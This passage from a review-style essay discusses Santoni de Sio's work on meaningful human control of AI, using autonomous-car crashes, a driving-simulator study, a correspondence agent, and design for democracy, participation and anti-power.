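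Veluwenkamp objects that this scheme uses the wrong kind of reason. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has only a motivating reason. Likewise, a driver who hasn't seen a cyclist may want to speed up, and a car that tracked her motivating reasons would do so. Veluwenkamp concludes that systems must track normative reasons, which can also be proximal or distal.

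That seems right, but it causes another difficulty. On some moral theories, including many forms of consequentialism, everyone has the same normative reasons, because anybody has a reason to do what makes the world better. A system that tracks such reasons isn't tracking any particular person's reasons, so tracking can't help show who is responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that many reasons come with roles. For example, a supervisor has reasons to make time for her students that a passer-by doesn't have. They admit that this limits the theory to cases where someone occupies such a role.

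### A crash in 2016

In 2016 a Tesla Model S on "Autopilot" drove into a lorry that was crossing its path, and the Tesla's driver died. The sensors had not recognised the lorry. Autopilot could do part of the driving in some conditions, but the driver had to stay alert and be ready to take over. The car had warned him several times to take the wheel. Tesla argued that the car had worked within its limits and that the driver had not supervised it properly.

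Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply both conditions to this crash. If only the driver's proximal reasons count, the car met the tracking condition, since it would have slowed down if he had braked. But he also wanted to arrive alive, and the car did not respond to that. It didn't detect the lorry, and when he ignored the warnings, it didn't slow down and stop in the emergency lane. So more automation can sometimes give people more control.

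It was also doubtful that the tracing condition was met. The makers of such a car may know its limits but use the terms and conditions to pass responsibility to the driver. The driver may accept it while overestimating both the car and his own ability to take over, especially if he has had no training and the system is called Autopilot.

Either condition can hold without the other. If an engineer had known exactly what the sensors would miss and had accepted responsibility for releasing the car anyway, tracing would hold but tracking would not, because the car would still have hit the lorry. Tracking would hold without tracing if the car reliably avoided lorries and stopped for inattentive drivers, but nobody was in a position to understand how it did so or when it would fail.

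All four gaps can arise in a crash like this one. The driver can say that he was misled, and the company can say that it warned him, which leaves culpability uncertain. A driver who survived might be unable to explain to the lorry driver why his car had kept going. Officials who allowed such cars on the road would owe the public an explanation, and might have to get it from the manufacturer. If the designers knew that people are bad at watching a machine that usually works, and regarded this as the driver's problem, the gap in active responsibility came before the crash.

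### Institutions, roles and training

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after it failed to brake in time and the operator on board did not intervene. Abbink and colleagues report that only the operator was found liable, although US accident investigators named the company's poor safety culture as a key cause. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this verdict rests on too narrow an idea of control. The car was also driving as part of Uber's plan to test unfinished technology on public roads, and Arizona had allowed the tests to attract technology companies. They think Uber and Arizona also share the blame, at least on the face of it, and owe the victim's family and the public an explanation.

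On this wider view, control is partly social. People's responsibilities depend partly on their place in a recognised system of duties, so a badly organised company can leave a well-built machine out of control. But assigning someone a duty doesn't give them control. Abbink and colleagues similarly argue that the law cannot declare a person to be in control merely because it would be convenient to have someone to hold accountable.

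Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this point against the suggestion that NATO's existing targeting procedures would keep autonomous weapons under control. A general would have to judge how accurate the weapon is, whether it can obey the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and whether her staff could switch it off at once. Requiring these judgments in a procedure doesn't make her able to make them. She also needs enough training and experience to feel that the weapon's actions are her own.

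The remedies therefore go well beyond software. Drivers of partly automated cars may need new training and licences, and planners can give the cars separate lanes to keep them away from cyclists. Designers should give users a fair chance to check a system before relying on it, as a pilot checks an aircraft. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also want technology companies to develop a culture of responsibility, like aviation's safety culture. That may be difficult where a company's incentives discourage it.

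### Testing control in a simulator

The theory gives designers an aim but no way to check whether they have achieved it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues have turned the theory into four properties that are more practical. A system should have clear moral and technical limits on where it may operate. People and the system should have compatible representations of each other and of the situation. People should have the ability and authority to control the outcome. Each action should be linked to at least one human who is aware of being responsible.

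In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) used these properties to design a simulator experiment with 24 drivers, aged 23 to 36, from the student and research community at TU Delft. Each made nine drives of under two minutes, eight of them with automation. The drivers had to overtake slower traffic on a two-way road, but they could only steer, and the car kept to 50 km/h. On every automated drive, the automation failed without warning and the car headed for a motorcyclist, so the driver had to step in. On four of these drives, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel throughout. On the other four, the automation gave up control when the driver turned the wheel firmly enough, and later resumed it.

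When drivers shared the steering, they reacted faster to the failures and stayed further from a collision. After each drive they rated from 1 to 10 how much they had felt in control, responsible, understood by the car and so on. The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the drivers' behaviour, and confirmed one: the more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt understood by the car. Contrary to their expectations, slower reactions went with a stronger sense of control.

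The car was following a recorded path and had no understanding of the drivers. George and colleagues infer that careful tuning of the steering may be enough to make drivers feel understood. This is a problem for measuring control by asking drivers, because a manufacturer could improve their ratings without making the car more responsive to their reasons. The group of drivers was small and fairly uniform, and the researchers present the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as findings about drivers in general.

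Control may also be a matter of degree. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) adapts the tracking and tracing conditions to scientific research and argues that scientists have more control over their tools when the tools meet these conditions more fully.

### AI agents

A driver can at least intervene sometimes. AI agents take many small actions in a row, and a person who approved each one would lose the benefit of having an agent. Baum and colleagues imagine a professor whose agent handles her correspondence. It declines a meeting with one student because the slot is taken, and with another because the request came at short notice. Each refusal is reasonable, but by the end of the week most of the people it has turned away are students, which she would never have wanted.

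Baum and colleagues treat this as a failure to track distal reasons. They propose that the professor write down beforehand what the agent is for, what it may not do, which values should guide it, and when it must consult her. She then reviews what it did and revises the instructions. If something goes wrong, she has to answer for it even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. Someone would then be morally accountable even where nobody is culpable. This is an untested philosophical proposal, and it works only if the agent responds to the instructions.

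The professor also sets the instructions. Baum and colleagues want other people to be able to challenge these instructions, and would consult those affected when reviewing the agent's work. Without these safeguards, the students would depend on a system under meaningful human control but have no control over it themselves. Rosa could be in the same position if her company's managers understood their app perfectly, took full responsibility for it, and had it do exactly what they wanted.

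## Design for democracy, and how the book was received

In the last part of the book, Santoni de Sio turns to the risk citizens face when a company decides which political posts they see, or when a government uses AI to influence what they hear. Citizens have fewer options than the professor's students, who can at least complain to her department. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees citizens as caught in the middle, because technology companies are competing for power over states while states use technology to gain power over citizens.

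Uğur Aytaç (2022), in *Digital Domination*, explains why social media companies' position counts as domination. A company can remove or bury a post that criticises the government, so citizens have to contest the government partly on the company's terms. It can also affect how citizens talk to each other. For example, if its software gives angry posts more readers, anyone who prefers to argue patiently gets a smaller audience.

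### Deliberation and experimentation

Chapter 10, "Design for democracy: Deliberation and experimentation", takes up half of this part. Deliberation and experimentation both have a long history in democratic theory. An invented case shows what they would mean for a designer. A city is considering a data centre beside a wetland and wants to consult residents online, using AI to sort the replies. The cheapest version would count how many residents are for and against.

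Deliberative democrats, of whom Jürgen Habermas is the best known, think a count isn't enough. In their view, a decision is legitimate if the people it affects could accept it after exchanging reasons. The designer would therefore put residents in small mixed groups, give them all the same evidence, and have them respond to each other before anyone votes. AI could translate for them and group similar comments. Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026) review many such hopes in *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, but warn that AI summaries can leave out dissent and that people may not see what happened to their contributions.

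Experimentation also means expecting the first version to be partly wrong. John Dewey thought a public learns what its problems are by trying things out together, and DiSalvo's *Design as Democratic Inquiry* (2022) describes design experiments that could help keep local democracy alive. Our designer might run the consultation in one district first, publish what went wrong, and let residents change the questions and the software before the next round. This approach suits AI because people often can't tell in advance how a system will affect them. It works less well for the data centre itself, which the city can't easily try out and then remove.

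The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich supports deliberation about how to govern AI, but doubts that wider participation is worth the time and money it takes. He argues that AI coerces people only where an institution, such as a court, already did. Maas replies that nobody can opt out of the systems that hospitals and benefit offices now use. That is a good reason to involve representative groups in decisions about those systems, which is all Maas asks for, but a weaker reason to consult the public about every app.

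### Aesthetic engagement and anti-power

A consultation that relies on exchanging reasons favours people who are used to doing so, but a resident who has never read a noise regulation may still know what it's like to sleep next to a humming building. Ohren and colleagues cite the political theorist Nardine Alnemr, who warns that software that corrects grammar can exclude storytelling and non-standard language.

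Chapter 11 is called "Expanding democracy: Design for aesthetic engagement and anti-power", though Routledge's website has "affective" instead of "aesthetic". In philosophy, "aesthetic" can refer to perception and feeling as well as beauty. TU Delft lists critical design among the book's topics. Critical designers make things that provoke questions instead of solving a client's problem. In our example, a critical designer might put loudspeakers in the streets nearest the site and play the expected hum of the cooling fans every night for a week, so that people who would never read the acoustic report could form an opinion about the noise.

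But propagandists also appeal to feelings, and whoever sets the loudspeakers' volume could mislead residents. Anti-power, the capacity to resist domination, gives residents some protection against this. In a 1996 article, "Freedom as Antipower", Pettit described three ways to create it: protecting the powerless, regulating how the powerful use their resources, and giving the powerless resources of their own. The city could protect nearby tenants from eviction, make the company publish its water use, and pay for residents to hire their own engineer, who could check the volume. Residents would also depend less on the organisers' willingness to listen, which deliberation alone doesn't guarantee.

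### Postcolonial and more-than-human design

So far the designer has consulted only the residents. Chapter 12, "Technology and the future of democracy: Postcolonial and more-than-human design", considers who else is affected. The data centre needs minerals mined elsewhere, and its AI models may depend on poorly paid workers who label data. Neither the miners nor the data workers have a vote in the city. Postcolonial designers point out that such arrangements often follow colonial patterns, and people in rich countries still tend to set the standards for everyone else. These designers would want the miners and data workers to help decide what the consultation is about, not just answer its questions.

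A procedure can look fair and still leave such people out. Ohren and colleagues cite the Global Assembly, a citizens' assembly on the climate, whose selection algorithm excluded people from Pacific island states on grounds of fairness, even though these states are among the places climate change affects most. If everyone on earth has an equal chance of selection, a very small country will usually get no seat, so someone has to decide whether fairness means equal chances for individuals or a voice for the worst affected.

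More-than-human designers also take account of animals, ecosystems and sometimes machines, which for the city means the wetland. New Zealand did something similar in 2017, when it made the Whanganui River a legal person with two guardians, one nominated by the Crown and one by the Māori tribes with interests in the river. Guardianship fits awkwardly with freedom as non-domination, because a river can't dismiss a bad guardian the way miners could dismiss a bad representative. Other people therefore need to check the guardians.

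### Four workshops with built-in obstacles

The Digital Democracy Lab was a practical trial of ideas close to those in chapter 10, although Ohren and colleagues, who report on it, don't cite the book. They think a single human supervisor can't represent a whole society and often lacks the power to question an AI system's basic assumptions. They propose "democracy-in-the-loop", in which groups of citizens oversee and adjust such systems during use. *Human Centered AI for Democracy* examines the same idea in four EU projects, including the one that ran the Lab.

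The Lab held workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin in October and November 2024, where about 70 people in total discussed how the EU could make the transition to AI fair for workers. Most of the Brussels group worked in policymaking or civil society. The Kraków group were economics students, the Dublin group worked in technology and design, and a local NGO recruited the Madrid group, who were aged 18 to 70.

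Each group used a chatbot that was built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and drew on thirty academic, policy and news documents. The Lab's designers added obstacles, which they call "meaningful frictions", to make people stop and think, whereas designers usually try to make chatbots effortless. Participants first took a thirty-question quiz, and the system gave each of them one of eight personas, such as "technology skeptic" or "worker advocate", which affected how it framed its answers. The Lab showed participants this profiling, which online platforms tend to hide, and invited them to discuss it. Participants had to agree on a prompt, which a facilitator typed in, and then they criticised the answer together. The designers had deliberately made the answers read like bland policy papers.

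In several sessions, people had to agree on a prompt, which led them to discuss what they wanted to know before they turned to solutions. Many disliked the personas, which they found polarising and too simple. *Moments of Reading* (Viader Guerrero, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues against giving stakeholders fixed identities in advance. The paper follows a 2023 workshop in Delft, where participants used cards to explore what "AI", "democracy" and "design" mean. The Lab's groups also disagreed about which documents to trust. Participants in Kraków rejected government sources, while those in Madrid were wary of the news media. People in both cities asked about local problems that the chatbot couldn't help with.

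Ohren and colleagues report that people responded to the obstacles with curiosity and criticism. But their evidence consists of field notes and hour-long debriefs with the facilitators, and no comparison group used an ordinary chatbot. The facilitators may explain much of the good discussion, and Ohren and colleagues conclude that human facilitators remain essential. Other research from the same project found that people often trust AI too much when it sounds like an expert, and the Lab can't show whether obstacles would help such people outside a workshop.

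It also gave people very little anti-power. They could inspect the documents and choose among them, but they couldn't redesign the obstacles, and no institution had to act on what they said. Ohren and colleagues recognise that whoever designs the obstacles has power over the participants, and that badly designed obstacles can be used to manipulate them.

### Power that comes from ownership

Even the Lab's designers depended on a model that belonged to OpenAI. Critics can object that design doesn't remove power that comes from ownership and law. EPD's *Big Tech Decides Our Collective Destiny, But No One Elected Them* reports that the founders of Meta and Alphabet keep control through share structures that give them more power than their stakes would. EPD's *Democratic by Design* (2026) points out that companies like these can also switch off services that governments rely on. Better satellite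 design would not have stopped Elon Musk from refusing to turn on his Starlink satellites for a Ukrainian attack, an example Maas gives.

Maas applies the objection to participatory design, in which developers involve the people a system will affect. If developers can decide whom to invite and which suggestions to use, participants depend on their goodwill, like the kind owner's staff. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein described participation as a ladder that runs from manipulation, through token consultation, to real power for citizens. Maas thinks participation in AI needs to reach the top of the ladder, where people could also refuse a system altogether, which they can rarely do now. The EU's AI Act doesn't give them that power, since the recitals Maas quotes mention involving stakeholders only "when relevant" or "where appropriate". Maas wants the law to put an independent person on the design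 team to suggest whom to include and check what the developers do with participants' input. Participants could then contest the result.

Santoni de Sio's best reply is that he counts laws and institutions as design too. Ownership is a bundle of legal rights, and a legislature can divide it up differently. In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, Aytaç (2024) proposes giving boards of randomly selected citizens the authority to govern the platforms' algorithms. Shareholders could keep their shares but would lose control over what billions of people see. Nationalising a platform would instead give that control to the state, which could use the ranking software against its opponents, and somebody would still have to design that software.

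The boards would also meet a standard that Nasi (2026) sets in *When is AI democratic?*, that AI should redistribute power and make power relations more equal. But they might be less independent than they sound, since their members would need the company's engineers to explain the algorithms. Designers can work out how such a board should operate, but a legislature would have to create it, probably against heavy lobbying. The philosopher Viola Schiaffonati accepts a similar limit in IWM's *For a New Culture of Technological Design*, where she calls for more attention to the power of design but denies that good design can solve every problem with AI.

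### The launch and after

Mondai, an AI centre in Delft, hosted the book launch on 11 June 2024. Santoni de Sio was to present the book and discuss it with Aytaç, from Utrecht University, and Cristina Zaga, from the University of Twente, whose research is close to the book's final part. Zaga works on care and the future of work, using approaches such as design justice and more-than-human design. Neither guest seems to have published their comments.

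Searches in English and Italian found no review of the book. Capasso and Santoni de Sio's *IA e politica tra libertà, lavoro e design* (2024), a related chapter in Italian on AI and politics, appeared in a collection published a month before the book. Other researchers have mostly engaged with Santoni de Sio's articles, especially those on meaningful human control and responsibility gaps.

Maas's dissertation follows the same pattern. Its subject is very close to the book's, and Santoni de Sio and Aytaç both sat on the committee for its defence in January 2025. It cites Santoni de Sio's articles from 2018 and 2021 but not the book, which came out more than three years after Maas began the project. The dissertation therefore makes a parallel argument without assessing the book's.

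Maas's main claim is that the people who develop and deploy AI systems dominate those who have to live with them, in hospitals and public offices as well as on online platforms. The remedy is to "design for non-domination" by changing institutions as well as software. Earlier chapters present value-sensitive and participatory design as effective ways to hold developers accountable, but according to the last one, even better regulation may not address the cause.

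To find that cause, Maas considers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used an AI system to look for fraud and mainly harmed people from immigrant backgrounds. Maas thinks AI does more than worsen the domination of groups that are already marginalised, because ChatGPT also disrupted the work of teachers and scriptwriters, whatever their background. A company could release this new technology before any law required it to consider the interests of either group. Maas therefore blames an economic order that favours innovators over the public, and suggests looking for one in which businesses put the public interest ahead of profit.

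This explains why fixing one system at a time isn't enough. But Maas also says that "potential successful innovators" dominate everyone in a modern digital society, even before they have affected them. That stretches the idea of domination a long way, since nobody yet knows who most of these innovators are, which makes them hard to bring under control.
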